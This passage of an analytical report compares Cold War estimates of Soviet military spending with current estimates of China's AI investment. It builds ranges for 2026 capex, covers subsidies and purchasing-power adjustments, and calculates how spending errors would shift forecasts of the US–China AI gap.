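| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

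The later official figures confirmed that the published Soviet budget had been false, as the CIA had said for years, but the CIA's own estimate was almost twice the new official number. SIPRI, which relied on published Soviet data, had come within 1% of that number.

That number is not a very good test, however. The papers of the Soviet arms negotiator Vitalii Kataev, held at the Hoover Institution, show how officials prepared the disclosure. In April 1987 one official proposed "artificial formulation" of a figure that would compare respectably with Western countries' spending as a share of national output. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed releasing the true total because he thought it was too low for anyone to believe.

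The disclosed figure also left out subsidies to weapons makers. Steinberg calculated that the defence ministry paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons and equipment in 1988, and that subsidies to the factories and their suppliers added another 44.7 billion. The ministry was paying less than half the cost, so its purchases understated state support, as a cheap loan or a discounted electricity contract does. CIA analysts thought the full total for 1989 could be 130–160 billion roubles. Steinberg's upper limit was 133 billion, or just over 15% of national output, which is close to the CIA's share for 1980. The CIA's estimate therefore looks about right if it was meant to include the subsidies, but nearly double the official figure if it was not.

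One document gives a much higher figure. In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret Soviet report from 1981. It put defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles. Harrison calculates that this would be more than a fifth of GNP after removing items that national accounts do not count as defence. Major powers have normally reached that level only in wartime or on the eve of war. But nobody has established where the photocopy came from, and some of its figures are suspiciously neat. For example, spending on maintaining the armed forces is exactly 40% of the five-year total, and weapons purchases are exactly 25%. Harrison gave the document 21 points out of 40 for authenticity.

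More than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, Harrison concluded of its military spending, "We know it was large but we do not know how large." Soviet leaders may not have known either. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the true figures, and the CIA suspected that the government had never calculated the full subsidies. China may likewise have no official total for its support of AI, since ministries, cities, state banks and investment funds each keep their own records.

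### The dispute over China's military budget

Wilson Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (2024) that today's debate over Chinese defense spending closely mirrors the earlier one over Soviet spending. He wants the US government to train analysts to make such estimates again.

Figures for China's annual defence spending differ by a factor of three. The official budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion. In recent years SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies have put actual spending 27–33% above the official figure, which would mean $295–309 billion in 2024. Senator Dan Sullivan said in September 2023 that China was probably spending close to $700 billion. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimate $471 billion in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*.

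Most of the difference comes from two adjustments. The first adds 726 billion yuan of spending outside the official budget, which raises the total to about 2.4 trillion yuan, or $333 billion at the market exchange rate. Fravel and colleagues include the People's Armed Police, the coast guard, some construction, military pensions and family support, and military research, which CSET tried to estimate from a gap in the science budget.

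They then add similar items to the American side, mainly veterans' benefits and homeland security. This raises US spending from $825 billion to $1.23–1.32 trillion, so China's total is 36–38% of the US total even after the second adjustment. They criticise a 2020 Heritage Foundation study by Frederico Bartels for removing research spending from the American budget and then comparing the result with a Chinese figure that included extra military research.

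The second adjustment is for purchasing power. Some high estimates convert China's entire military budget at the purchasing power parity rate for the whole economy. In 2017 that rate was 4.2 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was about 6.8. Converting the 2.4 trillion yuan at 4.2 gives about $570 billion. Reaching $700 billion would take either more spending outside the budget or a rate of 3.4.

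Wages are the most disputed part of this adjustment. The economist Peter Robertson estimated in 2019 that 1.2 yuan buys as much military labour in China as a dollar does in the United States. Fravel and colleagues compared actual pay and got a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar, since an American sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and the Chinese equivalent about 7,300 yuan. They also argue that American and Chinese soldiers are not comparable, because the Americans usually serve longer and train more realistically. Pricing Chinese soldiers as if they were American repeats the step that inflated the dollar estimates of Soviet spending.

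The adjustment for equipment goes the other way, because a yuan buys less machinery and equipment than the market rate implies. World Bank surveys put the rate for these goods at 9.3 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues therefore use separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment. Together, the conversions add $138 billion to their total, more than the $101 billion that came from the missing items. Their equipment rate may understate how much China's money buys, because it covers machinery in general, much of which China imports, while Chinese shipyards build warships at home with relatively cheap labour.

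Fravel and colleagues also compare the high estimates with China's weapons. China has fewer modern fighter aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. This is good evidence that China has not spent that much for long, but weaker evidence about spending in 2024, because a fleet accumulates over decades and China is building ships quickly. Counting the weapons delivered each year would be a better test.

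### Counts, costs and reviewers

The Soviet record only partly supports the idea that physical counts are more reliable than financial estimates. In 1976 the error was in the prices, not the counts. But in the late 1970s the CIA misjudged how many weapons the Soviet Union was buying. Economic analysis sometimes corrected the counts, as when CIA analysts found that intelligence forecasts of fighter aircraft and missiles for Soviet and Chinese air defence were unrealistically high because the factories could not expand fast enough.

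Forecasts of physical output were less accurate than counts of what already existed. In March 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at 550–600 million tonnes a year and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983 and, after a dip, 624 million in 1987. Noren explains that the CIA had underestimated the oil reserves and the government's willingness to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. The estimate that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents resembles the CIA's better counts, since most of those chips have already been made and sold. Forecasts that memory shortages will hold back Huawei are more like the oil forecast, because Beijing could likewise put more money into memory production, although new factories take years to build.

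The 1976 revision is also the clearest case of a higher spending estimate indicating lower efficiency. Soviet factories needed far more roubles than the CIA had thought to make roughly the same weapons. Similarly, if China turns out to have paid twice as much for its chips as analysts assumed, it has no more computing power than they estimated, and each unit cost more.

This reasoning works only when the count covers what the money bought. Research has no simple unit to count, so extra spending on it could produce better weapons or AI models without changing the number of tanks or chips. Akhromeev also believed that Soviet weapons were cheap to make, and noted that exporters earned good profits by selling them at world prices. Steinberg's subsidy figures suggest that subsidies accounted for much of the low cost.

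Outside reviewers did not reliably improve the estimates. William T. Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of its main critics, calculated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 8–10% a year after inflation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending*. The CIA's own estimate of 4–5% turned out to be too high for the years after 1975. The figures that Russian officials released later grew by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1980 without adjusting for inflation, so Lee's rate could be right only if the subsidies they left out grew much faster than the budget.

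Lee and another critic, Steven Rosefielde, separately suggested that the CIA had colluded in Soviet disinformation. Yet Lee estimated 93–106 billion roubles for 1980, and the CIA estimated 94 billion. The critics were right that the figures before 1976 were much too low, so their general suspicion of the agency did not show which of their numbers to trust.

Insiders had their own biases. When CIA analysts cut their estimate of Soviet growth in 1983, senior officials in the agency and the Defense Department resisted because Reagan's military build-up was accelerating. A later draft paper, which the CIA never published, argued that the Soviet leadership had planned the slowdown.

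## Adding the evidence into one range

Estimates of AI investment overlap, cover different years and sometimes measure different things in the two countries, so an analyst has to compare them before adding any of them up. The CIA avoided the overlap problem when it added tanks to soldiers because it counted each of them once.

The American figures also vary. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI infrastructure spending by the major American technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025. It gives a projection of close to $600 billion for AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, about a quarter less than Rhodium Group's $800 billion.

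For government research, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI. That is close to the $2.8 billion that American civilian agencies budgeted for 2025. For state shareholdings, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts $27.6 billion of US government deals announced between January 2025 and July 2026.

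| Method | Scope | Year | China | United States | Ratio | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private deals (Stanford HAI) | Recorded private funding of AI companies | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 to 1 | Overstates the American lead, because it omits state funds |
| Capex (Rhodium Group) | AI capex in China, data-centre investment in the US | 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 6 to 1 | Either way, mainly because of ByteDance |
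| Capex with a lower US figure (Congressional Research Service) | AI-related investment | 2026 | $139 billion | Close to $600 billion | 4 to 1 | Understates the lead if the US figure is the narrower one |
| Computing power (Epoch AI) | Location of AI chips added since 2022 | 2022–2026 | 10% of the world total | 72% | 7 to 1 | Overstates the lead in usable computing, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad |
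| Data-centre capacity (Everlyn and colleagues) | All data centres, for AI or not | End of 2026 | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 2.3 to 1 | Understates the lead in AI, because many Chinese halls do not suit it |
| Government research (Recorded Future) | Central government, civilian AI | 2025 | Several billion dollars | $2.8 billion | About 1 to 1 | Unknown |
| State equity (Beraja and colleagues; Hillman) | Broadly defined AI in China, all industries in the US | 2000–2023; 2025–2026 | $184 billion | $27.6 billion | Not comparable | Too high for AI on both sides |

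The 23 to 1 ratio compares how much private investors put into AI companies, while the 6 to 1 ratio compares how much companies spend on infrastructure. When Alibaba buys servers with its profits from online shopping, the purchase adds nothing to the deal total, but its full price counts as capex. When OpenAI raises $40 billion, the full amount counts toward the deal total, though much of it goes on salaries and rented computing. The first ratio is a better starting point for judging whether a Chinese start-up can raise money. The second ratio, or a count of chips, is better for judging how much computing power China is building.

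### Which figures can be added

A safe rule is to list the uses of investment, such as chips, buildings and salaries, and add only the part of each new figure that pays for something not already counted. Suppose a guidance fund buys 1 billion yuan of new shares in an AI laboratory, which spends 500 million on chips, 300 million on renting servers from Alibaba and 200 million on researchers' pay. If capex surveys cover both companies, they already include the chips and Alibaba's servers, so only the 200 million for pay should be added. Adding the whole stake would count 800 million yuan twice.

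| Figures | Add them? |
|---|---|
| Private deals and state equity | Yes, after removing any state money already in the deals |
| Capex and state equity | No, except for the part that pays for salaries and other uncounted costs |
| Capex and bank loans | No, because the loans help to pay for the capex |
| Capex and the value of installed chips | No, because they are the same machines |
| Capex and researchers' pay | Yes |
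| Interest savings, tax breaks and cheap power | Yes with one another, as a measure of state support, but not with capex |

In the United States, too, adding the $285.9 billion of private deals to the $420 billion of infrastructure spending would count a lot of money twice.

### A worked range for 2026

The range starts from companies' AI capex. The low case uses $92 billion, which assumes that ByteDance follows the smaller of its two reported plans. The middle case uses Rhodium Group's $139 billion, and the high case uses $165 billion, the top of Moody's range for leading Chinese technology companies.

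Data-centre landlords are probably the largest group of unsurveyed firms. ByteDance plans to spend $23–70 billion and rents nearly all of its buildings. If its landlords spend a third as much on those buildings as ByteDance spends, and the survey misses two-thirds of the landlords' spending, the missing amount is $5–16 billion. The three cases use $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, and the last also allows for smaller cloud companies.

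The evidence on local computing centres is thin. Asia Financial reports that state investment in AI computing centres was 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in one year, probably 2024, and 12.4 billion yuan in the following six months. The low case therefore uses $3 billion. The high case uses $30 billion, which is half the yearly cost of the reported 2 trillion yuan programme, and assumes that all of it is new spending. The middle figure of $10 billion is a guess. Even the full programme, at roughly $60 billion a year, is small next to the $760 billion of capital spending by the largest American cloud companies (Trivium China, 2026).

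The cases use $2 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion for government research, based on the estimated AI share of the science budget. Some of this money is spent renting computing from surveyed companies, which creates a small overlap. The cases exclude the pay of companies' own researchers because Chinese companies do not report it for AI. The American capex total also excludes it.

The last step subtracts spending on idle capacity. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports that an official Communist Party publication has warned about data centres without enough demand. The low case removes 10% of spending by companies and landlords, and 80% of spending on local centres, which are more likely to stand idle. The middle case removes 5% and 50%, and the high case removes 0% and 20%. These percentages are assumptions, since nobody publishes a national measure of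 how busy AI servers are.

| $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed companies and ByteDance | 92 | 139 | 165 |
| Unsurveyed firms | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Local computing centres | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Government research | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Idle capacity | −12 | −12 | −6 |
| Total | 90 | 155 | 225 |
| American lead, if the US total is $800 billion | 8.9 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| American lead, if the US total is $600 billion | 6.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

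The American total needs the same adjustments, but they change it little. Recorded Future gives a federal research budget of $11.2 billion for AI and information technology. Adding all of that to $800 billion and then subtracting 5% for idle machines gives about $771 billion.

The two ends of the range are less likely than the middle. In the low case of $92 billion, ByteDance and the three big listed internet companies would account for $85 billion at their current pace of spending. That would leave only $7 billion for Huawei, the telecoms operators and everyone else, unless much of the internet companies' capex is unrelated to AI.

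The high case is hard to reconcile with the shortage of chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $79,000 per H100-equivalent for the Horinger site, installing Huawei's entire expected output for 2026 would cost about $70 billion. To reach the high case, China would have to spend another $155 billion on imported chips, other Chinese chips, sites abroad, or buildings that have no chips yet. Some mixture of these is possible, but imports on that scale would be hard to miss.

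Several errors would also have to be in the same direction for the total to reach either end of the range. Some of them could be, because ByteDance's plan affects both the first line and the estimate for its landlords.

### How much state equity would change 23 to 1

The ratio for private deals is much more sensitive to hidden money because the Chinese figure is small. If the Chinese state put $20 billion a year into AI companies that the deals data missed, the ratio would be 285.9 ÷ (12.4 + 20), or about 9 to 1.

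| Unseen state equity in a year | Chinese total | Ratio | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Private deals alone |
| $7.7 billion | $20.1 billion | 14 to 1 | $184 billion spread over 24 years |
| $16 billion | $28.4 billion | 10 to 1 | Recorded Future's estimate for guidance funds |
| $20 billion | $32.4 billion | 9 to 1 | Assumption, above both estimates |
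| $273.5 billion | $285.9 billion | 1 to 1 | Amount needed for equality |

Closing the gap would take almost 2 trillion yuan a year, about 1.7 times what state investors committed in 2024 to Chinese private-equity and venture funds across all industries. Hidden state equity could therefore narrow the gap a lot but could not plausibly close it.

The $20 billion also has to be money that the deals data missed. If half of the recorded $12.4 billion came from the state and is also counted in the $20 billion, the Chinese total is only $26.2 billion and the ratio is about 11 to 1. Without that overlap, adding the US government's $8.9 billion purchase of Intel shares to the American side would leave the ratio at 9 to 1.

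The same $20 billion would barely change the capex ratio, because capex already covers most of what the money buys.

### Why agreement between estimates can mislead

PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) counts $10.5 billion of venture deals in 2025, close to the $12.4 billion in Quid's data. The similar totals suggest that both companies record much the same deals, but they are of little help in estimating unrecorded investment, since neither company can count a state purchase that never appears in deal records. The total can also change quickly, as PitchBook counts another $9.1 billion of deals in the early part of 2026.

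Recorded Future's figure of $16 billion a year for guidance funds may come from the same data as the $184 billion total, because $184 billion spread over eleven and a half years is exactly $16 billion a year.

Capex forecasts also share errors because they start from the same company guidance. Estimates of smuggled chips draw on many of the same prosecutions and news reports.

The agreement between capex and chip counts is better evidence because company accounts and customs records have different weaknesses. A company that hid a data centre from its investors would still have needed to obtain the chips. The check could still fail for a military site using chips from an undisclosed production line.

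All the spending estimates also depend on the exchange rate. Rhodium Group's estimate of 932 billion yuan is $139 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, but $130 billion at about 7.2, the rate implied by the 2025 conversions.

### Where purchasing power matters

Purchasing power parity makes sense for things China buys at Chinese prices, such as construction, electricity and most salaries, but not for imported chips. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely finishes 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, at lower unit costs than Western builders can achieve.

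Suppose the middle case of $155 billion consists of $100 billion for chips and servers, $45 billion for buildings and power supply, and $10 billion for pay. The whole-economy rates for 2017 used in the debate over China's military budget imply that a dollar's worth of yuan bought about 1.6 times as much in China as a dollar bought in the United States. Applying this ratio to the buildings, power supply and pay raises their value from $55 billion to $88 billion and the total to $188 billion. The ratio of American to Chinese investment then falls from 5.2 to 4.3.

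Applying the same factor to everything would give $248 billion and a lead of only 3.2 to 1, but it would add $60 billion of chips that do not exist. Even for pay, 1.6 may be too high, because the best AI researchers can work abroad, which raises their salaries.

Chinese-made chips need a correction in the opposite direction, because a dollar spent on Huawei's chips buys roughly 40% as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's. If half of the $100 billion is spent on Chinese chips, that half is worth $20 billion at Nvidia's prices, and the total falls from $188 billion to $158 billion. The two corrections almost cancel out, but making only one could move the estimate by $30 billion in either direction.

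### Support that American figures leave out

The US government also supports AI in ways the usual figures miss. Its share purchases have attracted the most attention, but outside counts differ. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 deals in July, and four days later Hillman counted 37. By October, Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, reported counts of 40 from the Cato Institute and 43 from the Council on Foreign Relations.

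There is no official list of the government's stakes. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* leaves out the federal development bank, because Congress explicitly authorised it to buy shares, and includes warrants that the government has not exercised. Many of the deals are in minerals or energy, so AI accounts for much less than the full $27.6 billion.

Intel is the largest holding and the hardest to classify. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for $8.9 billion, and by October 2026 the shares were worth $40.6 billion. The money came from chip grants and a defence programme, so listing it as both grants and equity would count it twice.

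Converting grants into shares probably reduced support for Intel, because the company had to give up an ownership stake in return for the money. But the government also gave up its right to reclaim money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

Intel's securities filings describe the deal, but there are no such filings for the government's stakes in private companies. Federal budget rules record a share purchase as money spent and have little means of recording later gains. The rise in Intel's shares therefore appears in no budget document, according to Roytburg. Henagan (2026), in *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*, argues for a new accounting method.

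Tax relief probably matters more. A 2025 law restored the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase, according to Chen's *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society. Suppose a profitable company buys $100 billion of servers. At the federal tax rate of 21%, it saves $21 billion immediately. Spread evenly over five years, the same tax savings would be worth about $19.1 billion today at 5% interest, so the subsidy equivalent is $1.9 billion. If $500 billion of American data-centre spending in 2026 goes on equipment, the relief is worth about $9.5 billion.

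The same law restored immediate deductions for domestic research costs, and a separate tax credit returns part of what companies spend on research. If an AI company spent $10 billion on qualifying research and the credit averaged 6%, it would save $600 million in tax. A loss-making laboratory could not use most of the credit until it owed tax. Listed companies usually report their research credits, but not how much relates to AI.

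Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, companies would save $15 billion if half of the $500 billion were exempt and $30 billion if all of it were. The actual saving depends on where companies build and on each state's conditions for the exemption. States report these costs differently, if at all, and there seems to be no reliable national total.

| American support | Rough size | How visible it is |
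|---|---|---|
| Federal share purchases | $27.6 billion announced in 18 months, for all industries | No official list |
| Immediate deduction for equipment | $9.5 billion a year, calculated above | Public law, but no total for AI |
| Research tax relief | Unknown for AI | Listed companies report credits, without an AI share |
| Tariff exemption for computer equipment | $19 billion in 2025, as cited by Chen | An outside estimate |
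| State sales-tax exemptions | $15–30 billion a year, if they cover half or all equipment | Varies by state |

The exemptions and the equipment deduction come to roughly $44–59 billion, or 5–7% of American data-centre investment. In China, cheap loans, discounted power for ten gigawatts of data centres and low returns on state shares would be worth $6–13 billion, or 4–9% of AI capex, under the assumptions used earlier for each. The Chinese estimate leaves out tax breaks, so actual support is probably higher relative to spending. But the American subsidy is likely to be larger in dollars because American companies are spending so much more.

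None of this tax relief should be added to the $800 billion, because it helps pay for spending that capex already includes. The value of the tariff exemption also depends on the benchmark. It is $19 billion compared with a country that taxes all imported computers, and zero compared with one that taxes none. Washington also takes money from the industry by collecting a share of what Nvidia and AMD earn from selling certain chips to China, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

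## How the uncertainty affects AI race forecasts

Estimates of China's AI investment in 2026 range from $90 billion to $225 billion, a factor of 2.5. The effect of this range on forecasts of the AI race depends on how money turns into better models. Forecasters usually assume that money buys chips, that laboratories use part of the chips' computing power for training, and that more training makes models more capable.

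### From money to model ability

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) quantifies most of this chain. It supplies the computing assumptions for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race to build AI that can automate AI research.

Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on computing in 2025. Dean puts the cost of an H100-equivalent that year at $25,000, so the company can buy 400,000. If it uses 40% of them for training, as Dean's leading company does, it trains on 160,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Dean assumes that training reaches 40% of that speed. In 100 days the chips would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025.

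The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At $40,000 each, a Chinese company could buy 250,000 H100-equivalents for $10 billion, which would shrink the training run to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The link between training and ability is the hardest to quantify, and it may be changing. Dean expects the leading company to cut the training share of its computing from 40% to 20% by late 2027 and raise the share for research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35%. A lab's progress would then depend more on how many ideas it can test and less on the size of its largest training run.

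### Where Chinese money enters the forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Spending plays a small part in this forecast. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and concludes that the gap in computing will stay roughly the same. Dean likewise keeps China's share of the world's AI computing at around 12%.

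The Chinese state matters in the scenario because it concentrates computing, whether or not it adds money. From 2026, all the new chips that China makes or smuggles go to one site, which holds 10% of the world's AI computing, about as much as a top American lab. Since recent counts put China's whole share at 9–10%, the government would have to take nearly every AI chip in the country to reach that level.

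There is little sign so far of a concentrated Chinese state push toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for AGI. State money has also tended to be spread across many projects. ChinaTalk reports that China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and that the head of Baidu called the competition among them a waste of computing power.

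Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios, in which US models lead Chinese ones by 12–24 months in 2028 if Washington closes the routes by which Chinese laboratories obtain American chips and copy American models, but by only a few months if it leaves them open. Chinese state spending has little effect in either scenario. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but argues that the money has not overcome export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Washington has already narrowed one of the routes by restricting overseas chip rentals in November.

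Recorded Future forecast in May 2025 that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030. It weighed several factors, including government funding, talent, regulation and computing. It based its estimate that China was three to six months behind mainly on model benchmarks, so a higher figure for state funding would not have changed that estimate.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts shares of computing, not the gap between models. It forecasts that China's share will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, measured by the power the chips can draw. It puts China's current share at only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The choice of unit changes the estimate by a factor of about two, nearly as much as the full range of spending estimates.

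### A formula for the effect of a spending error

A short calculation shows how far an error in Chinese spending could move a forecast. Define China's lag as the time since the American leader had as much computing as China has now. If American computing is U, Chinese computing is C, and American computing grows by a factor g each year, then

lag in years = ln(U ÷ C) ÷ ln g

If China really has k times as much computing as the forecaster thought, C becomes kC, and the lag shrinks by

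ln k ÷ ln g

If computing triples each year (g = 3), actual spending of twice the estimate shortens the lag by about 0.6 years, and four times the estimate shortens it by about 1.3 years. The calculation assumes that computing grows at a steady rate, that it is proportional to spending, and that a model's ability depends only on computing.

The result depends heavily on g, which has several possible values. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure seems the best one for comparing countries, although it covers the whole world. Individual laboratories have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadruples each year, while the world's total stock tripled in 2025.

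| What grows | g | Shift if k = 1.5 | Shift if k = 2 | Shift if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing by 2031 (Europe 2031) | 1.25 | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| New capacity since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| World stock in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| OpenAI's computing (Epoch AI) | 4 | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
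| Largest training runs since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |

At g = 2.5, China would be about five months closer in the high spending case ($225 billion) than in the middle case ($155 billion), and about seven months further behind in the low case.

The formula also gives a lag close to the one in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the Chinese project has 10% of the world's computing, and the American leader, whose computing grows 3.4-fold a year, has 15–20%. The formula puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with three to six in the scenario. Without the giant site, China's computing would be split among several companies. Dean expects the four largest internet companies to own 8% of the world's computing in 2027, or 2% each if split evenly, which would give a lag of 1.6–1.9 years. In this forecast, concentrating the chips therefore shortens China's lag by more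 than a year, while doubling its computing shortens it by about seven months.

The range of spending estimates is too narrow to account for the difference between Anthropic's two outcomes. If "a few months" means three, China would need two to five times as much computing to reach that outcome as it has in the one where it trails by 12–24 months. The high spending case is only about 1.5 times the middle one.

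Errors in spending estimates matter more in forecasts for the 2030s. *Europe 2031* expects growth in computing to slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, as shortages of chipmaking equipment limit supply. At that rate, doubling China's computing would equal about three years of growth. Chip factories that China funds today would also have had time to produce chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come in the 2030s. In its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

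### Why the formula often overstates the effect

The formula applies to lags that forecasters calculate from computing, not to lags measured by comparing models. Epoch AI compared models on its index of benchmark results and found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Finding that China had spent more would not change that lag, because it would not change how well those models perform.

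An error in one year's spending also changes the estimated lag less than an equal percentage error in the total. When a country's computing stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of it. If China secretly doubled its purchases in that year alone, its stock would be 60% larger, which would shorten the lag by about six months. Under the formula, doubling the whole stock (k = 2) shortens the lag by nine months.

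Better training methods reduce the effect further. If they double what a unit of computing can achieve each year, and Chinese laboratories keep up, effective computing grows fivefold a year. Doubling China's computing then equals only about five months of growth.

The largest correction applies when chips are scarce. If China doubles its spending but only a quarter of the extra money buys additional computing, with the rest going to higher prices or buildings without chips, its computing grows by 25% and its lag shortens by about three months.

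National totals are also a weak guide to the size of the largest training runs, because the leading laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five American developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. Google and Meta also use their chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. A country could therefore gain a lot of computing without training a larger model.

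OpenAI and Anthropic have recently increased their computing faster than the rest of the industry, so the leading American laboratories could pull further ahead of Chinese ones even if the ratio between the two countries' total computing stayed the same. Chinese laboratories would also struggle to combine the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's domestic chip supply as spread across many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs difficult but not impossible.

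### Whether money or chips limit China

Rhodium Group argues that both finance and chips limit Chinese AI. China's internet companies spend more on AI than they earn from it, and they cover much of the gap with money from online shopping and advertising. Those businesses depend on Chinese households, which are spending less freely. Rhodium Group therefore expects further expansion to rely on investors continuing to buy AI shares.

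Leia Wang's ChinaTalk article on China's AI bubble appears to contradict this, because it says that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint". But she was discussing an American rule that restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, not comparing money with chips. She argues that the rule will do little because the state has replaced foreign investors, and that Chinese companies mainly need customers abroad. Her evidence also comes largely from start-ups that raise venture capital, whereas most of Rhodium Group's total is spending by large companies.

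Over the past two years, the main limit on AI investment appears to have shifted from chips toward money. Chips were probably the tighter limit in 2025, since buyers would not have paid grey-market premiums if they had mainly been short of money. AI capex grew by only 33% that year. Rhodium Group expects it to double in 2026, when SMIC is supplying more chips and Nvidia's H200 has become easier to obtain. Money has begun to matter more now that the large internet companies' free cash flow is negative.

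Hidden state financing would add more computing in a year like 2026 than in one like 2025. The restrictions on overseas rentals could make chips a tighter limit than money again.

### What China's chip subsidies bought

Spending and results can diverge widely, as they have in chipmaking. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* reports that China spent about $142 billion on industrial policy for chips between 2014 and 2023, while the United States committed $39 billion. The figures come from Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. Scott Kennedy, who also revised the CSIS estimate of China's total industrial support, used them in a study published in March.

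Kennedy calls the Chinese effort a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge. Chinese companies account for 4.5% of the world's chip sales, while American companies account for more than 50%. SMIC has about 6% of contract manufacturing and is at least two to three generations behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Taiwan's government spent $16 billion over the same period.

Part of the problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kennedy's study puts SMIC's yield at 25–46% for its 7-nanometre chips and as low as 20% for the more advanced 5-nanometre ones. A factory with a 30% yield needs three wafers to make as many working chips as a factory with a 90% yield gets from one, so spending three times as much on wafers would buy no more computing power.

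The comparison is limited because its period ends before the United States paid out most of the money from its 2022 chip law and before China launched the third phase of its chip fund. Leading-edge results are also the wrong measure for much of the Chinese money, which went to older types of chips. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have gained market share as larger rivals moved capacity to memory for AI servers.

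Export controls also kept SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC's position shows that $142 billion was not enough to make up for the lack of those machines within ten years, but it is weaker evidence of what the money would have achieved with them. Because the controls are still in force, a forecaster who finds another $20 billion of state money for chip factories should not add $20 billion worth of AI chips to China's total.

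### Inferring hidden spending from small model gaps

The Next Web (2026) reports the investment figures behind the 23-to-1 ratio alongside a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. A reader could work backward from that small gap and conclude that China must be spending far more than anyone has recorded.

Epoch AI's chip data imply an American lead in computing of about 7 to 1, which gives a lag of about 2.1 years in the formula at g = 2.5, but the measured gap averages seven months. If uncounted chips alone explained the difference, China would have to have about four times as many chips as analysts have counted, which means more than 5 million additional H100-equivalents. That is over three times the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, and hiding so many would be very hard.

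Chinese laboratories seem to need much less computing for a given result. Epoch AI's data on models from 2025 include estimates of the computing used in training.

| Model | Developer's country | Training computing (10²⁴ operations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 | 145 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | 4.8 | 145 |
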